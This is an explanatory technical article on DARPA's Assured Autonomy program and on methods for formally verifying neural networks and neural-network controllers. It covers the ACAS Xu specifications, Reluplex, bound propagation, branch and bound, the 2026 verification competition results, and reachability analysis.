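# Verifying learned components before deployment in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

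## What DARPA asked for in 2017

Assured Autonomy was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range technology research for the US military. It paid university and industry teams to build tools for showing that vehicles using machine learning are safe, both before they go into service and while they run. The program manager, Sandeep Neema, briefed prospective bidders on the technical requirements on August 15, 2017. DARPA (2017) announced the program the next day and posted the formal call for proposals, HR001117S0045, on August 18. This account of the requirements is based on the briefing slides, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), not the call itself.

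### Why road tests and existing standards fell short

The obvious way to find out whether a driverless car is safe is to drive it a lot and count the crashes. The trouble is that human drivers, per mile, rarely kill anyone. US traffic deaths in 2013 ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, worked out how much driving it would take to match a car against that number. Suppose the car never has a fatal crash during testing. The miles needed are then

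n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence wanted and R is the chance of getting through any one mile without a death. With C at 95% and R at the human level, n comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

That is the easier case, because it assumes a perfect record and shows only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. To show that its death rate is 20% lower than theirs (with 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Neema put those two figures near the front of the brief, along with a cost of $6 billion.

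The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* described a later study of about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo. The study found fewer crashes per mile than human drivers have, though the article included reservations about the data. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles, and that a larger improvement takes fewer. For deaths, the figure is 11 billion miles, far more than the study covered. Waymo also collected its miles by putting its cars into service, whereas DARPA wanted the evidence before deployment.

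DARPA said that simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but that there was "very little confidence" in it for improbable, disastrous events, which matter most here.

Safety standards were the other half of the problem. A manufacturer traditionally follows a prescribed development process and then demonstrates compliance by testing the finished system. According to DARPA, these standards were developed for systems with a human operator, and they assume that a system stops changing once it is in the field. A system that keeps learning after deployment violates that assumption, and even a network that stays fixed after training fits the standards poorly. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company that led one of the program's teams, points out that civil aviation certifiers expect a complete specification of a component's correct behavior, and verification against it, before the component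 flies. Instead of a prescribed process, Neema favored a goal-oriented approach of stating explicitly what the system must do and must never do, then gathering evidence that it complies.

### Two braking systems

Neema compared two braking systems to show where the old methods stop working. In a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal, a sensor reads the pedal, and a computer sends an electrical command to the brakes. In an automatic collision-avoidance system, a camera records the road, a trained neural network interprets the picture, and an adaptive controller, which learns how the car responds, operates the brakes. Engineers can provide safety assurance for the manual system, but in Neema's view they could not do so for the automatic one.

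The network and the adaptive controller are both learning-enabled components (LECs), system parts whose behavior comes from a learning process. The car is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system (LE-CPS), a computer-controlled physical system that contains at least one LEC. DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, deliberately defines LECs broadly to include classifiers, control policies learned by trial and error, and algorithms that learn how a machine moves.

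For the manual brake, an engineer can write a specification, which states precisely which inputs or starting states it covers and what must be true for all of them. It might require the brakes to reach the matching force within a tenth of a second for every pedal pressure from zero to the maximum. A test checks one pressure at a time, while formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system meets the specification in every case it covers. The proofs and test results then go into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The argument starts with a broad claim ("the brakes are safe"), breaks it into narrower claims about components such as the pedal sensor and the computer, and gives the evidence for each.

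The automatic brake is hard to specify because its network takes in a grid of pixel values, and nobody can state exactly which grids contain a pedestrian. An engineer can write "The car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in its path", but has only example pictures to define "pedestrian" for the network. Neema later summarized this as "Data is the specification!" in slides for the panel *Should You Rely on That AI?* (Rogers, Zacharias and colleagues, 2021), and warned that undefined behavior lies just outside the regions where a learned component behaves well.

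### The four technical areas

DARPA divided the work into design time, before deployment, and operation time, after it. Design for Assurance, the first technical area, covered design time, with tools for designing and verifying learning-enabled systems and for producing evidence that they are safe. Assurance Monitoring and Control covered operation time, with learning algorithms that stay within safety limits and software that monitors the running system and intervenes when it deviates from safe behavior. Dynamic Assurance teams were to write assurance cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, in a form that a computer can re-evaluate while the vehicle is running. Integration and Experimentation Platforms supplied vehicles, simulators and test problems for the other teams.

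The areas depended on one another. The platform teams supplied the challenge problems. The design-time teams had to demonstrate their tools on suitable parts of those problems and pass the resulting evidence to whoever was building the assurance case. They might also have to tell the monitoring teams which conditions to watch.

### Six research challenges for Design for Assurance

Neema listed six challenges under this area, and invited bidders to add others.

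The first item on the list is compositional architectures, which are ways of building a system so that properties of the parts carry over to the whole. For the automatic brake, one analysis might show that the network's distance estimates are off by no more than two meters, and another that the controller stops the car in time when the estimates are that accurate. A compositional architecture lets engineers combine the two results without analyzing the entire car at once. Collins Aerospace planned to do this with contracts, which state what each component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold.

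DARPA also asked for formalisms, abstractions and modeling languages. These are needed to write the mathematical description of the system that a verifier analyzes, which has to include both a neural network and the physics of a moving vehicle. An abstraction leaves out detail to make the analysis possible. If it leaves out too much, the analysis reveals little about the real vehicle, so bidders had to explain how they would balance the fidelity of their models against the size of the problems they could handle.

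DARPA also asked for formal verification methods that scale and that cover both safety and liveness. The Vanderbilt Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes a safe system as one that does no harm and a live system as one that accomplishes its goals. A car that never leaves the garage is safe but not live, so it would not meet both requirements.

The fourth item was simulation that drives the system into behavior nobody anticipated. Replaying ordinary traffic mostly produces ordinary results, so the aim was to search for failures, for instance by varying the weather, the light and the position of an obstacle until the system does something wrong. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built such a toolkit, called VerifAI, which uses formal models and specifications to design and analyze systems with learned components.

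Test coverage, the fifth, measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. For conventional software, engineers can count how many lines or branches of the program have run. That count is nearly worthless for a neural network, since a single picture sends numbers through almost all of the code, and a perfect score doesn't show how the network will handle the next picture. Neema's panel slides describe classical notions of coverage as "meaningless" for such systems. The teams therefore needed new measures as well as new tests. One approach in the program was to measure coverage over the manifold of the data, roughly the small region that realistic inputs occupy among all possible combinations of pixel values.

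Finally, DARPA wanted tools that automatically generate assurance monitors from the design models. A monitor is a program that runs alongside the vehicle's other software and checks whether some condition still holds. The tools were meant to save engineers from working out by hand what each analysis had assumed and then writing the checks themselves.

In the brief, Neema treated formal proof as one of three sources of evidence, along with the architecture and test coverage. Neema labeled all three E′, for conditional evidence.

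### Why the evidence was conditional

Conditional evidence is DARPA's term for evidence about a learned component that holds only while stated conditions hold. All engineering evidence has conditions, and Neema acknowledged that assurance for conventional systems is only as good as the models and test coverage behind it. But those systems work in well-understood surroundings, so engineers can settle the conditions in advance and simply write "evidence" in the assurance case. A vehicle with LECs operates in places its designers did not fully describe, and some of its parts may change as they learn.

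In the two-meter example, engineers can prove at design time that the car always stops in time, provided its distance estimates are within two meters of the truth. That proof stays valid, but it can't show whether the estimates are that accurate on a foggy evening in a town absent from the network's training data. It narrows the problem to whether the estimates are accurate enough, which has to be checked continually while the car drives.

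The monitors had to check whether the condition held while the system was running. The design-time result supports the safety claim only while the condition holds. If it fails, the vehicle should switch to a safer behavior, such as slowing down. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems (LE-CPS)* (2021) describes the same division between design-time analysis, by proof and simulation, and runtime tools that keep the system within or close to the behavior already analyzed. DARPA called this combination continual assurance.

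A monitor usually can't check the condition directly, since a device that could measure the true distance would make the network unnecessary. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the current picture looking unlike the training pictures. The monitor can therefore be wrong too, and the final claim about the vehicle depends on it.

### Targets, phases and teams

Neema's brief included numerical targets for each phase. The Design for Assurance targets concerned scalability, meaning the size of system the tools could handle.

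| Stage | Planned length | System size | LECs | LEC complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in 2017 | – | 10+ dimensions | No figure ("N/A") | – |
| Phase 1 | 18 months | 20 dimensions | 1–2 | Low |
| Phase 2 | 15 months | 40 dimensions | 2–4 | Mid |
| Phase 3 | 15 months | 100 dimensions | 4–6 | High |

A dimension here is one of the quantities that make up the system's state. A car on a flat surface needs at least four: two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. The steering angle, a second car and the controller's internal variables all add more. The difficulty grows much faster than the number of dimensions. If a tool divided every dimension into ten intervals and checked each combination, 10 dimensions would give ten billion cases and 20 would give ten billion times as many. Reaching 100 dimensions therefore requires better mathematics, not only faster computers.

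DARPA marked the table as being for "illustration purposes" and told bidders to propose their own metrics, so these were not contractual requirements. The brief also did not define low, mid and high complexity, though a network with a handful of inputs and one that processes camera images each count as a single LEC. The baseline is probably the most informative row, because it shows that in 2017 DARPA had a number for conventional systems but none for systems with learned components.

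The same table had a target for physical testing. Neema put current practice at 10,000 to 100,000 trials and wanted a thousandfold reduction by Phase 3, to between 10 and 100.

The brief illustrated the phases with an imaginary autonomous ship. In Phase 1 the ship would learn to recognize other vessels, and the teams would build an assurance case that it complied with the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. Later it would learn to pursue an evading vessel, and then to predict how that vessel moves. The schedule ran from May 2018 to April 2022.

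The program used different platforms from those DARPA had expected, and three instead of two. Boeing provided the air platform, Northrop Grumman the undersea platform, and the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, working with HRL Laboratories, the land platform. All three hosted demonstrations at the end of Phase 1, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). The main teams working on formal verification were Vanderbilt University, the University of Pennsylvania, Collins Aerospace with Stanford University, HRL with Carnegie Mellon University, and Imperial College. Berkeley and Vanderbilt worked on simulation, while Berkeley and the University of Minnesota, a partner of Collins, worked on test coverage.

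The competition drew 34 offers. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, Vanderbilt's contract grew from $7.2 million to $9.9 million, and its end date moved from April 2022 to August 2024. According to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*, HRL's contract covered the first three technical areas and ran until September 2024, more than two years past the original plan.

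## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

Once training stops, a neural network is a fixed function that turns one list of numbers into another. In theory, the same input always gives the same output. When considered without the sensors that feed it or the vehicle it steers, the network is the easiest learned component to prove anything about.

### Writing the specification

The standard test case is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system chooses one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, but the table takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. The networks do the same job in under 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time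 left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten rules for these networks. Rule 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Its specification starts with a set of inputs:

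- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- a direction within 0.06 radians of dead ahead
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder

The condition on the outputs is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. A verifier searches this set of inputs for a counterexample, an input that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input to confirm the failure. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds for every input in the set. Earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which leave gaps between the points tested.

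Local robustness is a different kind of specification. It requires the network to give the same answer for a chosen input x and every input whose components each differ from those of x by at most a small distance δ. Katz and colleagues found that, around one input they tested on an ACAS Xu network, the advice could change when δ was 0.05 but not when it was 0.025.

Unlike Rule 3, which is a claim about aircraft, local robustness is only a claim about consistency. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is still locally robust if it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the picture. But anyone can write a local robustness specification without knowing what the inputs mean, so it is the usual choice for image networks, for which a rule like Rule 3 is hard to write.

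### Why ReLUs make the search hard

Each neuron in these networks adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A positive sum passes through unchanged (the neuron is active), and a negative sum becomes zero (the neuron is inactive). If someone knew which neurons were active, the network would be a linear formula, and linear programming could quickly search for counterexamples. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 of these neurons, which allows 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons.

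Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies all of them. One ReLU is enough to compute a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

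This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of n such clauses is n only when every clause holds. A method that always found counterexamples quickly would therefore also solve these puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The result concerns only the worst case. It doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, or that large networks can't be verified, because the networks in the proof exist only to encode puzzles. A counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but no known way of checking that no counterexample exists is always that quick.

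### Reluplex

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons. General-purpose solvers did little better on the ACAS Xu networks. The commercial optimizer Gurobi was given eight simple problems, with four hours for each. It solved three almost immediately and ran out of time on the other five. According to its logs, it got stuck whenever it had to split a problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

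Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts with values that violate some of the constraints and repairs them one by one. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. The two can temporarily violate the ReLU function until Reluplex adjusts one to match the other. If the same neuron needs five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each variable can take. Often, splitting about 10% of the neurons narrowed the ranges enough that the others needed no splitting.

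Rule 3 held on all 42 networks tested, after just under eight hours of computing in total. Rule 1, which limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower, took about 110 hours to check on 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. Reluplex also timed out on Rule 7, which covers almost every position and speed.

A counterexample to Rule 8 confirmed that a network disagreed with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Rule 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the rule was at fault. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the team later decided that this was acceptable.

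### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Later tools mostly work by computing bounds on the output. A very small network shows how. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 2.5. It is true, because the largest possible value of y is 2, but a verifier has to prove it.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes intervals through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful. In fact, y cannot reach 4, because the first neuron would need x₂ = 1 and the second would need x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as unrelated, and in a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer.

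Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. If z ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero), that line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels out, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. That is enough to prove, for example, that y ≤ 3.2, but not to decide whether y ≤ 2.5.

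Both methods are sound. They never report a false property as proved, because the true outputs always lie inside the computed bounds. Neither method is complete, which would mean that it could settle every question in its class given enough time.

### Branch and bound

To fix this, the verifier goes back to splitting neurons into cases, but only where the bounds are too loose. In the example, it starts with the first neuron.

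1. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU gives 0. The second gives at most 2, so y ≤ 2 and this case is finished.
2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU gives exactly x₁ + x₂. Relaxing the second neuron as before still yields only y ≤ 3, so the verifier splits that one as well.
   - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
   - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is also at most 2.

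The verifier proves the property in three cases, whereas trying every combination would have taken four. The saving is small here, but in a network with hundreds of neurons a single good bound can eliminate an enormous number of combinations. In the worst case, the verifier still has to try every combination, as one would expect from the NP-completeness result.

### The 2026 competition

Neural network verification tools have competed in an annual contest, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reported thirteen.

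The organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. There is no penalty for running out of time. The organizers then rescale the points so that every benchmark, or set of related problems, counts equally. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reported a counterexample has to produce it.

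Specifications use a common text format called VNN-LIB, which describes a counterexample to the property. For the small network above, the file would give the ranges of x₁ and x₂ and the condition y > 2.5. Version 2.0, new in 2026, can also describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. Katz and colleagues had needed to compare two runs for a stronger form of robustness, which covers any two nearby inputs instead of fixing one. They placed two copies of a network side by side, but could prove the property only for small networks.

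The main track had 3,373 problems. The table shows the top five tools and one deliberately simple entry.

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
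| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound, and runs its calculations on a graphics processor. The α is the slope of a line αz that bounds the ReLU from below. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust the slopes to get the tightest result. The β part uses the assumption behind each case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, when calculating the bounds.

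SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for counterexamples and computes the same kind of optimized linear bounds, but never branches. It found nearly as many counterexamples as the leaders but only about a quarter as many proofs. Part of the gap in proofs is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck, which placed second, is largely the work of Claude Code, a coding agent that developers at Stony Brook University used to build it in two months. None of Vibecheck's answers in the main track counted as incorrect. Two teams from DARPA's program also took part. Vanderbilt University entered NNV, and Collins Aerospace supplied a benchmark of 62 problems on networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft part has left. Seven tools settled all 62.

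The ACAS Xu networks allow the most direct comparison with 2017. The competition uses the same ten rules and applies the first four to all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement. The competition also included 100 logic puzzles of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

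### Why size is a poor guide

Ladner and colleagues list networks with between a few hundred and 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training). Larger networks were not consistently harder to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone controller) | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
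| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. A change that small leaves most neurons fixed as active or inactive, so the tool has few neurons left to split into cases. The first 15 properties took less than half a minute each, and the last three took about 18 minutes each. Only two of the thirteen tools proved anything about the smallest network in the table.

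How hard a network is to verify seems to depend mostly on how many neurons can switch between active and inactive within the input set, and on how tightly the tool can bound the network's other operations. A benchmark called ReluSplitter takes an existing network and builds another that computes exactly the same function but has more neurons that can switch, which makes verification harder. Vision transformers are difficult because they contain operations other than ReLUs that are hard to bound with straight lines. A parameter count would therefore have been a poor way to define the complexity levels in DARPA's 2017 targets.

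All but two of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to settle involve images. The vision transformers account for 77 and CIFAR-100 for 40. These figures somewhat understate what the tools can do, because the designers of both benchmarks removed the images that were easy to verify, and the time limit was 100 seconds.

ACT's result on the vision transformers deserves suspicion. The tool, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, at little more than a second each. It received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had also removed images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. On other benchmarks, ten of ACT's answers counted as incorrect. Until someone checks its proofs, 123 is the safer count of proved instances. The organizers'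 long-term goal is to require tools to submit proofs that others can check.

### Real numbers and floating point

All the reasoning so far treats the inputs and weights as real numbers. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. That order varies between processors and software libraries. The network that runs on a vehicle therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

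Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. PyRAT, one of the 2026 entries, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

The competition ran into the same problem when judging counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both be judged correct. For the same small network, the specification y ≤ 2.0001 is true, since y never exceeds 2. But a tolerance of 0.0001 would let x₁ go up to 1.0001 and y reach 2.0002, so the judges would have to accept a counterexample to a true specification.

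In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then ran the network on that input in one fixed software setup. If the output broke the rule with no error allowed, the counterexample was accepted, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output broke the rule only when the judges allowed an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full marks, but the counterexample didn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The organizers' run also involves rounding, so a borderline result could differ on another machine.

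### What a proof covers in a deployed component

Engineers can deal with rounding by proving slightly more than they need. If they can show that rounding on the vehicle's computer never shifts y by more than 0.01, then a proof over the real numbers that y ≤ 2.49 guarantees y ≤ 2.5 there. They also need a verifier that handles its own rounding safely.

The proof also applies only to the exact weights that were verified. If a team retrains the network or compresses it to fit a smaller chip, it has to run the verifier again. For a network the size of those in ACAS Xu, this now takes minutes at most for each rule, so a team could do it after every change.

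The input set is a more serious restriction, and it makes this evidence conditional in DARPA's sense. For Rule 3, a monitor can check whether the proof applies to the current measurements by comparing five numbers with their limits, but it cannot check whether the sensors are right. A local robustness proof covers only very small changes to one chosen picture. A new frame from a moving camera will almost never match a test picture that closely at every pixel, so a thousand such proofs may not cover any frame the vehicle's camera captures. They are better understood as a measure of how stable the network tends to be.

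Even a proof that covers the right inputs applies only to each output of the network separately. A proof of Rule 3 shows that the network won't advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is closing head-on. It doesn't show that the turn the network advises instead will keep the two aircraft apart, because that depends on how they move over the following seconds and on what the network advises next.

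## Proving safety when a network controls a physical system

VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu, tells pilots to climb or descend. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem in which the pilot's aircraft is descending toward another about 130 feet below. The networks give new advice every second, and much of it leaves the pilot some choice of how hard to accelerate. The networks pass the test only if the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds.

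If the descent starts at 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay far enough apart even when the pilot always picks the worst acceleration that the advice allows. At 22.5 feet per second, they stay far enough apart only if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and at 25.5 they come too close either way. The networks are the same in every case, so verifying them alone is not enough. A proof of safety has to include the plant, the physical system under control, which engineers describe with equations of motion.

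### One cycle of the analysis

The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. Tools can rarely compute it exactly. They compute an over-approximation instead, a set that is easier to handle and certain to contain the true one. Vanderbilt's program team, in slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a procedure that alternates between the controller and the plant:

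1. Take a set of states, such as every speed from 20 to 21 meters per second and every position within 10 centimeters of the lane's center.
2. Bound the network's output over that set, with the methods used for a network on its own.
3. Hold the output fixed for one control period, often a tenth of a second, because the vehicle's computer sends commands at regular intervals.
4. Advance the plant's equations through that period for every state in the set and every command within the bounds.
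5. Check whether any of the resulting states is unsafe. If none is, return to step 2 with the new set.

If the reachable sets contain no unsafe state, the system is safe for as many periods as the tool has covered. If they do contain one, the system may be able to reach it, or the over-approximation may be too large. Tools usually run simulations to look for a real failure, and return "unknown" if they find none.

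The timing in step 3 can change the verification result. One of the competition's problems requires a network to bring a pendulum within one radian of upright in half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that the network does this when it sends a command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, can model only a network that updates its output continuously, and with continuous updates the same controller is too slow.

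### How the error builds up

Suppose the state is a single number x and the controller is u = −0.5x. The state one period later is x′ = x + u, so the controller halves x every period. A tool that bounds u without tracking how u depends on x will instead calculate that the range of possible states grows by at least half every period.

| Periods | True set | Width | Set with u independent of x | Width |
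|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.8, 1.2] | 0.4 | [0.8, 1.2] | 0.4 |
| 1 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.2 | [0.2, 0.8] | 0.6 |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.3] | 0.1 | [−0.2, 0.7] | 0.9 |

In the first period, u lies between −0.6 and −0.4. The tool gets its lower limit of 0.2 by adding u = −0.6 to x = 0.8, but the controller outputs −0.6 only when x is 1.2. Interval arithmetic causes the same kind of error inside a network. The error is worse in a feedback loop because each period starts from the inflated set computed in the last one. After ten periods, the true width is about 0.0004 and the computed width is about 23. If negative values of x were unsafe, the tool would raise a false alarm after two periods.

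### Keeping the state and the command linked

The solution is to write the state x and the command u in terms of the same variable. Let x = 1 + 0.2a, where a ranges from −1 to 1. Then u = −0.5 − 0.1a, and x′ = x + u = 0.5 + 0.1a, which has the correct width of 0.2.

Vanderbilt's NNV uses star sets to prove safety. A star set describes each state as a center plus multiples of some fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the multiples. According to *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020), this preserves the relationship between the plant's state and the control input, which an earlier method based on polyhedra lost. NNV's exact method, which works only for linear plants, splits a star in two when a ReLU could be either active or inactive, so the number of stars grows quickly over time. A faster method encloses all the stars in a single box at the end of each period but loses some precision.

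Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania's program team, turns the network into something that tools for physical systems can already analyze. It applies to networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, use the fact that the slope of this curve is σ(1 − σ). They introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1 and define g(t) = σ(tz), so that

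dg/dt = z · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5

At t = 1, g equals σ(z), the neuron's output, so solving the equation gives the same result as running the neuron. All the neurons in a layer evolve together for one unit of artificial time, and then the next layer starts. No real time passes for the plant during these steps. Verisig passes the network and the plant, now both written as differential equations, to an existing tool called Flow*.

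Flow* represents sets with Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For instance, if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, then sin x is x − x³/6, give or take 0.0003. Only the small error interval loses track of how sin x depends on x. Taylor models suit vehicles because their equations contain many sines and cosines of the heading. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool, combines Flow*'s Taylor models with the linear bounds from α,β-CROWN.

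CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes. These resemble star sets but also allow squares and products of the variables, so they can represent curved sets. For example, a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the parabola formed by the points (a, a²), while a star set, which cannot curve inward, must also include the area above it.

All these sets still become too loose when the starting set is large, so tools often split the starting set into pieces. Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They tried to prove that the car reaches the top with a score of at least 90, which tests liveness as well as safety. Verisig proved this for 12 pieces of the starting range, taking 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the thirteenth, which contained a real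 counterexample with a score of 88.

### Barrier certificates

Unlike step-by-step analysis, which stops at a time the user chooses, a barrier certificate has no time limit because it doesn't compute the steps. In the example above, x never moves farther from zero, so a state that starts within 1.2 of zero stays within that distance however long the system runs.

For a plant that moves continuously, the certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

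- B is zero or less at every starting state.
- B is greater than zero at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B equals zero, the system's motion makes B decrease.

To become unsafe, the system would have to push B up through zero, and B is always falling there.

The hard part is finding the function B. In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues fitted a candidate function to simulated runs, then used a solver to look for states that violated the conditions B must meet. They started a new simulation from each counterexample and used the results to improve the candidate. They tested the method on a car following a straight line at constant speed, a very small system with only two states, the car's distance from the line and its angle to it. On average, the method took 153 seconds for a network with 1,000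 neurons and 746 seconds for one with 300. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, since a different kind of function might have worked.

### A racing car in a hallway

The Pennsylvania team also tried its method on a real car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a small racing car around a right-angled turn in a hallway. The car carried a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along 1,081 rays. The networks used only 21, 41 or 61 of these rays and had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons each. The model of the car had four states (two for position, plus speed and heading), and further equations predicted what each ray would measure from any position.

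The specification required a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimeter strip in the middle of the hallway to stay at least 0.3 meters from the walls for seven seconds. Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve 21-ray networks. It had to cut the strip into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 centimeters, and each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. With 41 rays, it proved it for 98 of 100 slices on one network and failed on the other, and with 61 rays it proved nothing.

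Analyzing the networks took only about 10% of the computing time. Most of the rest went to analyzing the plant, especially the LiDAR. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls, and the tool has to analyze both cases.

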